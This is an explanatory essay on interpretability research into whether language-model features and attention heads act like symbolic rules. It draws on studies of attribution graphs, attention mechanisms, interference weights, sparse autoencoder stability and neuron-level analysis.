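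The mechanism for "Aunt Sally" was looser than the rule "find the last time this word appeared and copy what came next". At the second "Aunt", the heads attended more to names, especially those of aunts and uncles. Features for the name of an aunt or uncle were active on "Sally" because other heads had earlier moved information there from "Aunt", guided by features for first names and for titles that precede a name. When the researchers removed the aunt-or-uncle features from the attention scores of between 3 and 10 percent of the heads, Haiku stopped repeating "Sally" and offered generic names for aunts. They had to change so many heads partly because others compensated. When they held the other heads' attention patterns fixed, changing less than half as many was enough.

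A variation with "Aunt Mary Sue" shows how conditions can combine. After the second "Aunt Mary", features for "Mary" pair up with features for "the token after Mary", and aunt-or-uncle features pair up with each other. These pairs interact little and contribute to the score separately, much as each condition of ContField added a third to the score in the production-system transformer.

The most telling example for the comparison with symbol systems is a pair of yes-or-no questions about a banana. Haiku answers yes to "The color of a banana is yellow?" and no when "red" replaces "yellow". Kamath and colleagues traced the yes back to features for "plausible properties of things" and the no back to features for "discordant statements". Both sets of features received strong input from features on the word "banana". Those input features differed somewhat between the prompts, but not in a way that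 explained the opposite results.

The model's answers depended on which attention heads carried the information. One set, called concordance heads, attends from the color to "banana" when the two fit, and another set, called discordance heads, does so when they don't. Replacing one "yellow" feature with a "red" one in the inputs to these heads' attention scores changed the answer from yes to no. The same heads also seemed to distinguish correct from incorrect sums in "18+5=23?" and "18+6=23?". There was no clear sign that the model first worked out the right color or sum and then compared it with the one in the question.

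The banana cases may well follow a rule, roughly "if the property fits the thing, mark the statement as plausible". A graph with fixed attention would omit the rule's condition, so it would show similar features leading to opposite conclusions for no visible reason. Someone testing whether features follow general rules would count this as a failure. The same heads handle colors and sums, so the rule would also be more general than an entry in a lookup table, though two kinds of question are a small sample.

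The method has limits besides its treatment of MLPs. It explains attention scores, but an attention weight also depends on the scores of every competing position, so a head may attend to one word because something suppressed another's score. Finding such cases still takes manual inspection. Many models also build positional information directly into the scores, which a list of feature pairs leaves out. The lists can also be very long, since with 100 active features at each position, a single head has 10,000 feature pairs for every pair of positions. Finally, the scores include error terms, so the test of closure applies to the conditions of rules as well as their actions.

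### Replacing attention as well

Ameisen and colleagues suspected that single heads might be the wrong unit of analysis, because one behavior can be spread over several heads, as a feature can be spread over several neurons. This is called attention superposition. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (2025) proposes addressing it with Lorsa, which replaces each attention layer with thousands of simpler heads. Only a few of them are active at a time, and each writes along a single direction. The Lorsa heads were about as interpretable as SAE features.

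OpenMOSS, a team at Fudan University, has since combined Lorsa with transcoders in what it calls complete replacement models. In April 2026, Lin, Chanin and Hanna announced in *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* that anyone can draw such graphs for Qwen3-1.7B on Neuronpedia. Attention now has its own nodes in the graphs, each with a list of the features and pairs of features that led it to attend where it did.

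This restores conditions to the graph but brings back the problem of faithfulness. Kamath and colleagues broke down the attention scores of the model's own heads, so the parts had to add up to the actual scores. Lorsa heads are learned substitutes, like transcoder features, and could produce the right output by a different mechanism from the original heads.

Another option is to change the model. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) describes further training that sets most attention weights to zero. Graphs of the retrained model accounted for 90 percent of the attribution with 16.1 times fewer pairs of positions and 3.4 times fewer heads than graphs of ordinary GPT-2. These smaller graphs are much easier to read, but they describe the retrained model, and the original may have worked differently.

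### Variables in attention heads

Some of the best evidence for symbolic operations in a language model comes from attention-head research that used no sparse features. *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Yang, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) tested Llama3-70B, an open model, on short patterns of randomly chosen tokens. In an ABA pattern the third token repeats the first, and in an ABB pattern it repeats the second. After seeing two complete examples, the model completed a third, made of new tokens, correctly 95 percent of the time. Because the tokens were arbitrary, memorized associations between them would not have helped.

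Yang and colleagues proposed that three groups of heads do this in sequence:

1. In early layers, symbol abstraction heads label the last token of each example as an A or a B, depending on which earlier token it matches.
2. In middle layers, symbolic induction heads use those labels to predict whether an A or a B comes next.
3. In later layers, retrieval heads find the token that fills that role in the unfinished example and copy it.

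The third stage is close to what programmers call dereferencing, in which a program follows a variable to the value it stands for.

Their main experiment separates a token from its role. Shortened to one example each, the two prompts might be:

| Prompt | Complete example | Unfinished example | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (ABA) | cat dog cat | pen cup | pen |
| 2 (ABB) | dog cat cat | cup pen | pen |

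In both prompts, the complete example ends in "cat", but "cat" is an A in the first and a B in the second. The correct answer is the same for both. The researchers took the outputs of certain heads on the second prompt and inserted them at the same positions in the first. If those outputs represented "cat" or "pen", the model's predictions should not change. If they represented the role B, the model should favor "cup", which is wrong for both prompts. Its predictions shifted toward "cup", and the effect came from a fairly small number of heads, at the positions and in the order expected from the three stages.

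Other evidence supported this. Symbol abstraction heads attended from the third token to the first in ABA patterns and to the second in ABB patterns. Removing the most important heads of any one type quickly reduced the probability of the correct answer to zero. Removing the least important heads from the same layers had a similar effect only once almost all heads were gone. Symbolic induction heads were mostly different from the heads that repeat literal sequences, as in "Aunt Sally", and the correlation between the two scores was only 0.13. The correlation was 0.82 with heads that produce "function vectors", which earlier research had identified as summaries of the task in a prompt.

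These variables come close to what Newell and Simon or Fodor and Pylyshyn would call symbols. They have causal effects, the same operation applies to arbitrary tokens, and the model can recover a variable's value. But they are imperfect symbols, because the outputs of the first two types of head still contained some information about the particular tokens. Yang and colleagues conclude that the model probably implements only an approximate version of the mechanism.

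A graph with fixed attention would miss most of this. In the first stage, the key step is finding which earlier token matches, and the result is the attention pattern itself, which the graph holds fixed. In the third, "pen" would have an edge to the output, just as "Sally" did, but the graph wouldn't show that the model had looked up the value of a variable. The lack of general rules in such graphs is therefore weak evidence that the transformer has none. The results for Llama also don't show that sparse features are the symbols, since Yang and colleagues worked with the outputs of whole heads.

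### Do the variables need attention?

Symbolic mechanisms may not be specific to attention. Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, trained small networks from scratch on a similar task with one complete example. Their transformers developed symbol abstraction heads but not the other two types. Instead, the last position held the A and B tokens of the unfinished example in separate parts of the residual stream. Over the middle layers, the network rotated these parts in a way that depended on the rule, until the correct token was where the output could read it. So the stream in these models was more than a register, because successive layers changed how it represented the variables it held.

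Li and Webb tested whether a network used an abstract role by adding the average difference between its activations on ABA and ABB examples to its activations on new prompts. The flip rate is how often this made the network give the other rule's answer. With 10,000 possible tokens, the flip rate was near zero for networks trained on 200 prompts and reached 100 percent for those trained on 100,000. In another experiment, each token appeared in only one role during training, so a network could learn which tokens were A's and which were B's. The flip rate fell from 98 percent to almost zero, even though accuracy on prompts like those in training stayed near its maximum. A network can therefore solve the task without a general variable, so high accuracy on such prompts doesn't show that it uses one.

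This may help explain why the small transformers that Smolensky and colleagues trained failed on symbols that appeared in training only in very limited roles. Li and Webb found that more varied training produced more symbolic mechanisms, whether the variety came from more examples, tokens or rules.

Li and Webb then removed attention altogether. A plain MLP that received all the tokens at once reached a flip rate of 100 percent in each of five runs, so a network can use an abstract role in this task without attention. The flip test is fairly undemanding here, because it shows only that one direction switches the network between two rules, and Li and Webb say it is still an open question how the MLP implements its mechanism. An ordinary transformer's MLPs also don't receive all the tokens at once, and can compare tokens only after attention has brought information from them to the same position.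 In a language model, what gets brought together therefore still depends on the attention patterns, which standard attribution graphs hold fixed.

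## Does a feature obey the same rule on every prompt?

The rule on Fodor and Pylyshyn's tape turns an expression of the form P&Q into P, whatever P and Q are. An attribution graph traces a single run, so an edge in it could be an instance of a general rule or could hold only for that prompt. To find out which, we need to separate the prompt's effect on the edge from the effect of the weights.

### The part of a link that stays the same

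Dunefsky and colleagues made this separation for transcoders. When one feature acts on a later one directly through the residual stream, its activation depends on the prompt, but the virtual weight that multiplies the activation does not. For a cross-layer transcoder (CLT), Ameisen and colleagues write the virtual weight as

V = (d₁ + d₂ + … + dₙ) · e

Here e is the target's encoder vector, and the d's are the source's decoder vectors, one for each layer from its own up to the last one before the target. Suppose there are three such layers, and the dot products of their decoder vectors with e are 0.3, 0.2 and −0.1. Then V is their sum, 0.4. The source adds 2.0 to the target's input when its activation is 5, and 0.4 when its activation is 1.

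The rule "The source adds 0.4 times its activation to the target's input" holds on every prompt, but it covers only the source's direct effect on the target. The source can also act through other features or through attention heads, whose contribution varies with the attention pattern.

This makes the test of generality too easy to pass, because the virtual weights of any transcoder are constants, even if the transcoder imitates a network with random weights. The links also have to affect what the model does, and the features have to be broad enough that a rule covers more than a handful of prompts, but neither is guaranteed.

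### Links that never do anything

Every feature reads from and writes to the same residual stream, so nearly every pair of features in different layers has some virtual weight. Ten million features form nearly 50 trillion pairs. If their directions were random and the stream had 1,000 dimensions, a typical pair would overlap by about 3 percent, but with so many pairs the largest overlaps would reach about 25 percent by chance. Some large virtual weights may therefore connect unrelated features.

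In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) call such links interference weights and use small networks to explain them. For example, a network that only has to copy five features through a two-dimensional stream can space their directions evenly around a circle, 72 degrees apart. Each feature then has a virtual weight of 1 to itself, 0.31 to each of its two neighbors and −0.81 to each of the other two. A bias of −0.31 removes most of the interference. If one feature is active at strength 1, it comes out at 0.69 and the other four come out at 0. But if two features with a common neighbor are active together, that neighbor wrongly comes out at 0.31. This does little harm because it seldom happens when features are sparse.

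The copying task doesn't require the 0.31. When Olah and colleagues trained such a network twice from different random starting points, the useful weights were clearly positive both times, but the interference weights in one run were unrelated to those in the other. In a more realistic version of the network, useful and interfering weights overlapped in size, so no cutoff could separate them.

Something similar seems to happen in language models. Ameisen and colleagues listed the strongest virtual weights of a "say a game name" feature in their 18-layer model, and many led to features with no clear connection to games. They then sampled 1,000 features that are active in addition problems and checked whether each was ever active together with the features it links to, using about 150 million tokens of text. Even among positive weights in the top one-millionth, a significant proportion joined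 features that were never active together. The text may have missed rare cases in which those links are used, so they call the result suggestive.

A link that never operates during training still matters for the comparison with symbol systems, because it may operate on new inputs. The tape machine applies the same rule to an unfamiliar formula of the form P&Q as to any other. In a network with interference, an unfamiliar combination of features can activate links that training left uncorrected because they caused no errors. Olah and colleagues mention a hypothesis that interference is one cause of adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to make a network fail.

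### Using data to pick out the real links

To remove interference, Ameisen and colleagues weight each link by how often its two features are active together. They call the result target-weighted expected residual attribution, or TWERA:

TWERA = V × E[aₛ aₜ] / E[aₜ]

Here aₛ and aₜ are the activations of the source and the target, and E is an average over a large sample of text. The fraction is the source's average activation while the target is active, with more weight on the tokens where the target is strongly active. Here are three invented sources for one target:

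| Source | Virtual weight | Average activation alongside the target | TWERA |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0.50 | 0.4 | 0.20 |
| C | 0.05 | 10 | 0.50 |

A drops out, as intended, despite having the largest virtual weight. But C now ranks above B, although C's virtual weight is only a tenth of B's. If the same network ran on other text, where B's average activation alongside the target was 4, B's score would be 2.0 and it would rank first.

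In the 18-layer model, TWERA made the links of the "say a game name" feature much easier to interpret. It kept a sensible link to a feature for the sport of ultimate frisbee and removed many links to unrelated features. But Ameisen and colleagues also found many links with tiny virtual weights and high TWERA scores, so TWERA does more than remove interference. *Circuit Insights* (2025) objects that the method therefore depends on the dataset and is unreliable as a weight-based account.

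TWERA's dependence on data is acceptable if we use it only to find rules, just as we might run a program to see which parts of it matter. But the score doesn't measure the strength of a rule, because the rule for P&Q is the same whether a tape has many conjunctions or few. TWERA also handles inhibition badly. If one feature always switches another off, the two are never active together and their link scores zero, so the method would miss the second half of "A excites C unless B is active".

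Some evidence suggests that the scores track what features do. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) describe two features that are both active when a model is asked for the color of grass. Both respond to green in coding contexts and promote green-related tokens. Suppressing the first changed the answer from "Green" to "Red", while suppressing the second had no effect. The first feature's TWERA-ranked links led to features for color names, including a "say green" feature, while the second's led mostly to features for the numerical codes of colors. When the model was asked for the hex code for green, suppressing the second feature changed the answer from 00FF00 to 0000FF, the code for blue.

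So the two features follow different rules, though someone relying on their labels would have expected the same rule for both. In a wider test with ten groups of similar-looking features, Claude Opus 4.7 had to guess which feature in each group would change the studied model's answer. Adding the TWERA-ranked links to the usual descriptions modestly improved its score, from 0.446 to 0.355, where 0 is perfect and 0.5 is chance.

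### Ten thousand sums

Another way to avoid interference is to study only features that a single task uses. Ameisen and colleagues did this for addition in Claude 3.5 Haiku, with every prompt of the form "calc: a+b=" where a and b run from 0 to 99. For each feature active at the equals sign, they plotted its activation on a 100-by-100 grid with one cell per problem. The plot fully describes when the feature is active on this task, so nobody has to guess from examples.

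The main kinds of feature are:

| Kind | Example of when it is active | Pattern on the grid |
|---|---|---|
| Add | One number ends in 9 | Stripes |
| Lookup table | One number ends in 6 and the other in 9 | A regular grid of points |
| Sum | The total ends in 5 | Diagonal lines |

Each kind also has less precise members, such as a sum feature for totals near 92.

The middle kind, the lookup feature, is necessary because a single step can't go from separate digits to a feature for totals ending in 5, for the reason given earlier with 1 + 4 and 2 + 3. Two thresholds in a row can. Suppose "a number ends in 6" and "a number ends in 9" each add 1 to a lookup feature with a threshold of 1.5. The lookup feature is then active only if both of them are. The sum feature can have a threshold of 0.5 and take input from the lookup features for 0 and 5, 1 and 4, 2 and 3, 6 and 9, and 7 and 8, so any one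 of them is enough to activate it.

The virtual weights fit this scheme. After Ameisen and colleagues discarded features that were active on fewer than 10 of the 10,000 problems, most of the remaining links made sense. Features for saying a number that ends in 5 received input from the lookup features for 6 and 9, for 7 and 8, and so on. The pair 6 and 9 covers 200 problems, and the five pairs whose sums end in 5 cover 1,000. The links are the same on all 1,000, which an attribution graph for the single problem 36 + 59 could not show.

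Interventions on 36 + 59 mostly agreed with this account. Ameisen and colleagues set groups of features to the negative of their normal value:

- Suppressing the features for the final 6 weakened the lookup feature and the "ends in 5" feature, but left the estimate of about 92 mostly intact. Haiku confidently answered 98.
- Suppressing the features for the final 9 weakened the same path, and the answer was 91.
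- Suppressing the rough sizes of the two numbers weakened the estimate and left the final digit alone.

Ameisen and colleagues advise against reading much into numbers like 98 and 91. The 98 would fit a rule that adds the remaining digit to itself, since 9 + 9 ends in 8, but under that rule the second intervention should have given 92, since 6 + 6 ends in 2, and it gave 91. The interventions establish that the two paths are largely separate, but not a rule for what happens when one of the digits is missing. A tape machine would have had no rule to apply in that case.

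### Is "6 and 9 give 5" a rule?

The best argument that a feature obeys the same rule on every prompt comes from text that doesn't look like arithmetic. Lindsey and colleagues found the lookup feature for adding numbers ending in 6 and 9 active in a table of astronomical measurements, where a period that began at minute 6 and lasted about 39 minutes had to end at minute 45. It was also active in citations of the journal *Polymer*. Volume 36 came out in 1995, and a model can work out the year by adding 36 to 1959, the year before the journal's founding. When they replaced this feature with the one for 9 and 9, Haiku's prediction changed from 1995 to 1998. A rule over symbols should work this way, since changing a symbol should have the same effect on the result in a citation as in a sum.

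The result doesn't always go straight to the output either. When Haiku correctly answers 27 for "(4 + 5) * 3", the features for 4 + 5 promote the answer 9, as they would in a simple sum. Together with features for the type of expression, they also trigger later features that use the 9 as an intermediate step. The effect of the 4 + 5 features therefore depends on context, but the test of generality allows this because other features represent that context.

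The opposing argument is that a rule for addition should cover more than one pair of digits. Classical systems may contain tables, and children learn one for adding single digits, but the method taught in school also has a general rule for carrying, so it works for numbers of any length. Haiku's features instead combine the total's final digit with an estimate of its size. If the total ends in 5 and the estimate is 92, the answer is 95, because 85 and 105 are further away. This works as long as the estimate is off by less than 5.

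Each path also pushes its own partial prediction toward the output, and almost no feature represents the complete answer until the last layers. Ameisen and colleagues therefore describe the method as a "Graph of Heuristics", not as a single procedure. In a classical machine, a rule writes a symbol and the next rule takes it from there. In Haiku, "6 and 9 give 5" adds weight to every total that ends in 5 while other features add weight to other totals, and the answer is where they agree. (Asked how it had added the numbers, Haiku said that it carried the 1. Its graph for that exchange contained the same add, lookup and sum features as before.)

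The entry for 6 and 9 has a definite condition and effect and holds in very different contexts, so it passes the test of generality about as well as anything found so far. But it is a narrow rule, and addition as a whole is not one rule over these features. The table may also be an artifact of the transcoder that hides a more general method. Ameisen and colleagues discuss work by Kantamneni and Tegmark, who found that a few directions for a number's size and its remainders (its final digit, for example) preserve much of a model's ability to add. Some of the CLT's features match that picture, but others don't, such as a feature for totals that start with 95.

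Addition is also an unusually easy case. Before they had the plots, Ameisen and colleagues thought a lookup feature for 6 and 9 was a feature for sums ending in 5, because 5 usually came next. They had confused the rule's condition with its result. Nobody can list every possible input for a feature about refusing harmful requests, so similar mistakes there would be harder to catch.

### One operation in three languages

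Giving a model the same request in different languages tests how general its features are. Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. Of the 27 features they grouped as independent of language, 20 were active on all three prompts.

They then replaced the features for opposites with features for synonyms, taken from an English prompt, and Haiku gave a synonym of "small" in each language. When they instead replaced the features for smallness with features for heat, again from an English prompt, Haiku gave the opposite of "hot" in each language. The operation and the word it applies to can therefore be changed separately, and features found in one language work in the others. This is closer to a rule with a variable than the entry for 6 and 9 is, because the operation stays the same when the word changes.

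The model seems to share a representation across languages, but how much each feature contributes varies a good deal from prompt to prompt. Only 10 of the 27 features remained after pruning in all three graphs. The synonym features also had to be about four times as active as on their original prompt before the answer changed, although this figure was fairly similar in all three languages.

### Twelve ways to say "during"

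If "say during" were a symbol, we would expect one feature to be active whenever the model is about to output "during". Ameisen and colleagues looked for such a feature using twelve prompts that Haiku completes with that word, but each feature was active on only some of the prompts. Features also tended to be less general in larger CLTs.

A small dictionary might have one feature for a concept, while a larger one might have separate features for the contexts the concept appears in. This is called feature splitting. The features may all be readable, but a rule over any one of them covers only some of those contexts. It is as if the tape machine needed one rule for conjunctions about the weather and another for conjunctions about food.

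A related problem, feature absorption, leaves gaps in general features. Suppose a dictionary has a feature for US cities and another for New York. Both should be active on the words "New York". But if the New York feature's output also includes the US-city feature's output, one active feature can replace two, which lowers the sparsity penalty. The dictionary ends up with a feature for "US cities except New York", and any rule about US cities needs a separate entry for New York.

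Splitting creates a conflict between the closure and generality tests. Larger dictionaries leave less of the computation in error nodes, which helps closure, but their features are narrower, which hurts generality. In the extreme case, a dictionary with a separate feature for every prompt could have no error at all, but its rules would only list what happened on each prompt.

The model could have a shared state even without a shared feature. The twelve prompts lead to the same word, so the various features must all push the output in the same direction. Perhaps the model has one general representation, and the CLT splits it into several features because training rewards sparsity. In that case, the test with "during" is evidence that this CLT's features aren't symbols, but much weaker evidence about whether the model has symbols of some other kind.

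### Could groups of features be the symbols?

A symbol can take different forms. The letter A can be printed or handwritten, and a machine that treats all the versions alike has one symbol. Perhaps the "say during" features together form one symbol in the same way. This is roughly how Ameisen and colleagues use supernodes.

A group of features can act as a single symbol only if its members are interchangeable in the rules and its membership is fixed before anyone looks at the prompt. Supernodes don't meet the second condition, because researchers group the features by hand for each prompt. The three "Digital" features in the acronym example belonged together because only the initial D mattered there. In a sentence about the difference between a company called Digital and digital clocks, the same features might need separate groups. If researchers can redraw the groups for each prompt, they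 can make almost any set of features appear to follow a general rule. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that manual grouping makes it hard to study how mechanisms generalize, since different members of a category may be active on different prompts.

Similar meaning is also not enough for the first condition. The two "green" features would probably have gone into the same group because of their usual descriptions, but only one of them affected the answer to the question about grass. A better criterion would be that a group's members have similar links to later features, which can be checked across many prompts.

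In *Domain-Filtered Knowledge Graphs from Sparse Autoencoder Features*, Winnicki, Gnanasekaran and Darve (2026) take a step toward fixed groups. They selected features of an open Google model that are characteristic of a biology textbook, using history and geology textbooks for contrast, and arranged them in a hierarchy. A static graph holds the possible pathways between features in two neighboring layers, and a separate graph for each sentence shows which pathways are active. This division is promising because it resembles the difference between a set of rules and one application of them. The groups come from the hierarchy and aren't invented for each sentence, though how far they are merged still depends on the sentence. But Winnicki and colleagues evaluated whether the graphs are readable and recover the book's chapters, not whether the members of a group do the same job in the model.

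### From local graphs to global ones

Ameisen and colleagues say the goal of circuit research is a set of interpretable units whose connections are interpretable and valid everywhere. Their own work falls short by "only offering a locally valid attribution graph". They found the global connections mostly hard to understand, though they had some success beyond addition. For example, a general feature for harmful requests had incoming links from features for many specific kinds of harm.

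The most thorough attempt since then uses a far smaller model. In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) trained a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters and replaced its MLP with a transcoder. They then wrote out all 331 million virtual weights between tokens, positions, features and outputs, including those that determine attention.

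In the clearest known case of interference in a trained language model, the prompt is "ACETYLCHOLIN" and the model should continue with "E". But the strongest direct link from the last token, "IN", is to "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training text. Whenever this link affects the output, it makes the prediction worse. Other links normally outweigh it.

Turner and colleagues scored each weight on effectiveness, which is how much it changes the model's predictions, and helpfulness, which is how much worse the predictions become without it. Unlike TWERA, effectiveness can count a weight's role in switching a feature off. For example, one feature is active on new lines in computer code. Its most important weights were negative ones from features for other kinds of blank space, which stop it from responding in the wrong places.

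Removing the least effective 70 percent of the weights, each a possible rule, raised the model's prediction loss only from about 3.38 to 3.39. But that leaves about 100 million weights, more than 30 times the model's parameter count. Some of these matter very little, since Turner and colleagues estimate that 2.4 percent of all the weights account for 90 percent of the total helpfulness. That is still about 8 million weights, even though the model can barely write. They conclude that identifying interference is "necessary but not sufficient" for reading global circuits, and that the next step is to find better units than the present tokens and features.

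Other researchers are designing their methods to find general rules from the start. *Sparsely connected cross layer transcoders* describes transcoders in which each feature can depend on only a few earlier ones, and reports moderately encouraging preliminary results. *Interpreting LM parameters*, from Goodfire, proposes dividing the model's weights, rather than its activations, into components. On any given input, removing any combination of the unneeded components must leave the result unchanged. The paper argues that a method with this requirement should not split features at all.

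## Are sparse features the units the model computes with?

Even units that passed all four tests would have rivals, because one computation can have several correct descriptions. Suppose a layer holds two numbers, p and q, and the next layer computes ReLU(p) and ReLU(q). We could describe the same state by its sum s = p + q and its difference t = p − q. The next layer then computes

ReLU((s + t)/2) and ReLU((s − t)/2)

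Both descriptions are exact, require no details below the level of their units, and hold on every input. But p and q each affect only one later number, while s and t each affect both. With a thousand numbers instead of two, a bad choice of units could mean tracking a million links between earlier and later numbers instead of a thousand.

### Choosing between units

Simpler links are therefore one reason to say that the model computes with p and q rather than s and t. The links should also hold across contexts, because a unit that needs a separate rule in every context is a poor candidate for a symbol.

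Another reason to prefer one set of units is that it better predicts the effects of changing a unit inside the running model. Exact descriptions all predict these effects equally well, but every usable description of a language model is approximate, and some predict the effects better than others.

A set of units is also more credible if independent training runs recover it. If a tool returns different units when researchers rerun it with a different random seed, some of those units are artifacts of the tool.

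Hu and colleagues recommend treating the choice of unit as a hypothesis and revising it by looking for what stays the same across conditions. They cite research in which a model's overall algorithm stayed fairly constant across training, tasks and model sizes, while the components implementing it changed. The stable units may therefore be larger than single features.

Good scores on the usual evaluations of features are weaker evidence. Shi and colleagues describe an experiment with sparse autoencoders (SAEs) whose directions had to stay close to their random starting points. These SAEs scored nearly as well as fully trained ones on several of the evaluations.

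### Ninety-six dictionaries for one layer

In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs on the same layer of GPT-2's residual stream. Each had 16,384 features, with 64 active per token. The SAEs received the same data in the same order and differed only in their random starting points.

The researchers took each feature of one SAE and searched the other 95 SAEs for a feature whose direction had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with it. That threshold, an angle of about 45 degrees, is fairly loose, but two unrelated directions in so large a space would almost never meet it. About 52 percent of the features were stable, meaning they reappeared in at least 95 percent of the other SAEs. About 10 percent were unstable, reappearing in at most 5 percent.

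Removing stable features also did much more harm to the SAE's reconstruction and the model's predictions than removing unstable ones, even when Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many unstable features to compensate for their being active less often. Unstable features tended to respond to surface details. Substrings were mentioned in 39 percent of their automated descriptions, compared with 11 percent for stable features.

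The unstable features still had some structure. Gerasimov and colleagues found that they lie mostly in a subspace with fewer dimensions than the whole stream, and that roughly the same subspace recurs from one SAE to the next. A classifier trained to identify one SAE's unstable features by their directions did about as well on another SAE's.

They showed how this could happen using artificial data built from 100 known features in 32 dimensions. Eighty of the features pointed in unrelated directions, and the other 20 all lay in one plane. SAEs recovered the 80 in almost every run, but a learned feature from the plane reappeared in only about a quarter of the other runs. This is the same ambiguity as with the vector (4, 3), and an SAE can't resolve it because its training doesn't use the weights that later layers apply to the vector. If later layers respond only to where the activation lies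 in the plane, the plane is a better candidate for a unit than any direction in it.

The results for GPT-2 are less clear than those for the artificial data. The unstable features' subspace has an effective dimension of more than 450 in a stream of 768 dimensions, or 59 to 65 percent, against about 80 percent for the stable features. Even a random subspace of that size would contain about 60 percent of a typical vector's squared length, so the recurrence of the unstable features' subspace is much less informative than the recurrence of a plane would be. Gerasimov and colleagues also say that their results don't prove that every unstable feature arises in this way.

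Stability depends on the type of SAE as well. With similar numbers of active features, three types compared as follows:

| Type of SAE | Active features | Variance explained | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |

The cross-layer transcoders that Ameisen and colleagues trained use JumpReLU, but Gerasimov and colleagues tested only SAEs, so the figures may not apply to transcoders. The table also shows a conflict between closure and stability, since the SAEs that explain more of the activation have fewer stable features. Within the TopK type, raising the number of active features from 32 to 80 increased the explained variance from 86.2 to 90.2 percent, but it also increased the unstable share from 5.3 to 11.8 percent. More training didn't remove the problem, since the unstable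 share had leveled off at about 8 percent after 10 billion tokens.

As a control, Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights. The share of stable features fell sharply, although automated descriptions of the features could still score well. Stable features therefore seem to reflect something GPT-2 learned.

Stability across SAEs doesn't make features the units the model computes with. All 96 SAEs had the same training objective, so any distortion that the objective favors would recur in all of them. Feature absorption is one such distortion, because a "US cities except New York" feature makes the dictionary sparser in every run. A feature can also be stable without having any effect on the model's computation.

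Links between features also depend on the random start. Li took an attribution graph built on one pair of SAEs and translated it into the features of another pair that differed only in its random start. When each pair kept only its own active features, much of the graph was lost, and the lost part fell on features that had just missed being active. The two graphs may therefore differ more in which of several nearly tied features they count than in what they show about the model.

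### Back to neurons

Neurons are in one respect better candidates for the model's units than learned features, because an MLP applies its nonlinear function to each neuron separately. Rotating the neurons would therefore change what the MLP computes, whereas rotating the whole residual stream and adjusting the weights to match would leave the model's output unchanged. Smolensky and colleagues did much the same with their production system. Finding the neurons also doesn't require a second network, so they don't depend on a random start, and their contributions add up to the MLP's output with no error node.

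For a single MLP, neurons therefore pass the tests of closure and faithfulness automatically. That isn't enough to show that neurons are the units the model computes with, because a description in terms of transistors would pass too. Researchers gave up on neurons because they saw no simple, general rules for what neurons respond to and what they do, but recent work challenges that judgment.

Cammarata argues that the field misread its founding examples. In 2019, Cammarata and Chris Olah found a circuit in an image model where a car feature seemed to spread over unrelated dog neurons, as if stored there for later neurons to read. Cammarata re-examined the circuit and found that no later neuron reads that combination. Almost none of the neurons in the same model's last layer were interpretable, but after ordinary improvements to the architecture, with size and training data unchanged, 99 to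 100 percent of them were easy to interpret.

Cammarata reports that in the language model Qwen3-32B, roughly 90 percent of neurons have one main job, about 7 percent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 percent remain unexplained. Many neurons that look as if they respond to unrelated things seem to have started with one thing and expanded from there. For example, one began by detecting "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". The percentages depend on what counts as one job and on how weak an activation can be and still be included. Cammarata calls the whole account a working hypothesis.

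Shone and Dunlap studied both what activates neurons and what neurons output. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is active for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases it adds "John", a word that its automated description doesn't mention. Viewed as a symbol system's rule, the neuron has two unrelated conditions and one action. Shone and Dunlap also moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that they kept roughly the same meaning across most of the model, which is some evidence that this meaning is general. They also found that neurons' output vectors steered models about as well as directions found by training.

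It is less clear how many neurons a description has to mention. Tigges and colleagues removed the weakest 92.2 percent of the neuron activations they studied in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, and the model's prediction loss rose by only 2.9 percent. This model is a mixture of experts, which runs only a few of its many small MLPs on each token, and the researchers did not alter the one MLP that always runs. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) applied the same 2.9 percent limit on added loss to 23 open models. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons that a model has to keep on each token fell from 37.9 percent in the smallest model to 21.5 percent in the largest, but the number of neurons kept rose about twentyfold because larger models have many more of them.

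A list of neurons can therefore be much longer than a list of features. In the Qwen model, the remaining 7.8 percent was 320 neurons per layer. The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku had about 235 active features per token across all its layers. The comparison is rough, because the models differ and the features reproduce Haiku only approximately, but it shows why people who draw graphs might still prefer features.

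In 2025, Ameisen and colleagues compared transcoder features with neurons in their 18-layer model. They kept only neuron activations above a threshold and treated the rest as error. The features did better on both interpretability and graph scores. This is the best evidence for features on the criterion of simple links, but part of the neurons' disadvantage comes from the threshold. The neurons below it are known units with fixed outputs, unlike the contents of an ordinary error node. Lowering the threshold to zero would remove the error entirely but make the graph enormous.

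Other comparisons favor neurons more. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that MLP neurons are as sparse a set of units as SAE features, and traced circuits through those neurons. Shabalin and Piotrowski's comparison of slopes also favors neurons, because nearly all the transcoder features that matched the MLP's response to small changes were close copies of single neurons.

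The two sides partly measure different things. A neuron is certainly something the model computes with, but representing a fact or concept may take many neurons at once. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, although those neurons generally represent related concepts. If a rule about Texas has to include 50 neurons that always act together, the group is a better candidate for the symbol than any single neuron in it. A sparse feature could be a good label for such a group, or it could mix neurons that do different jobs.

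### Making the links sparse

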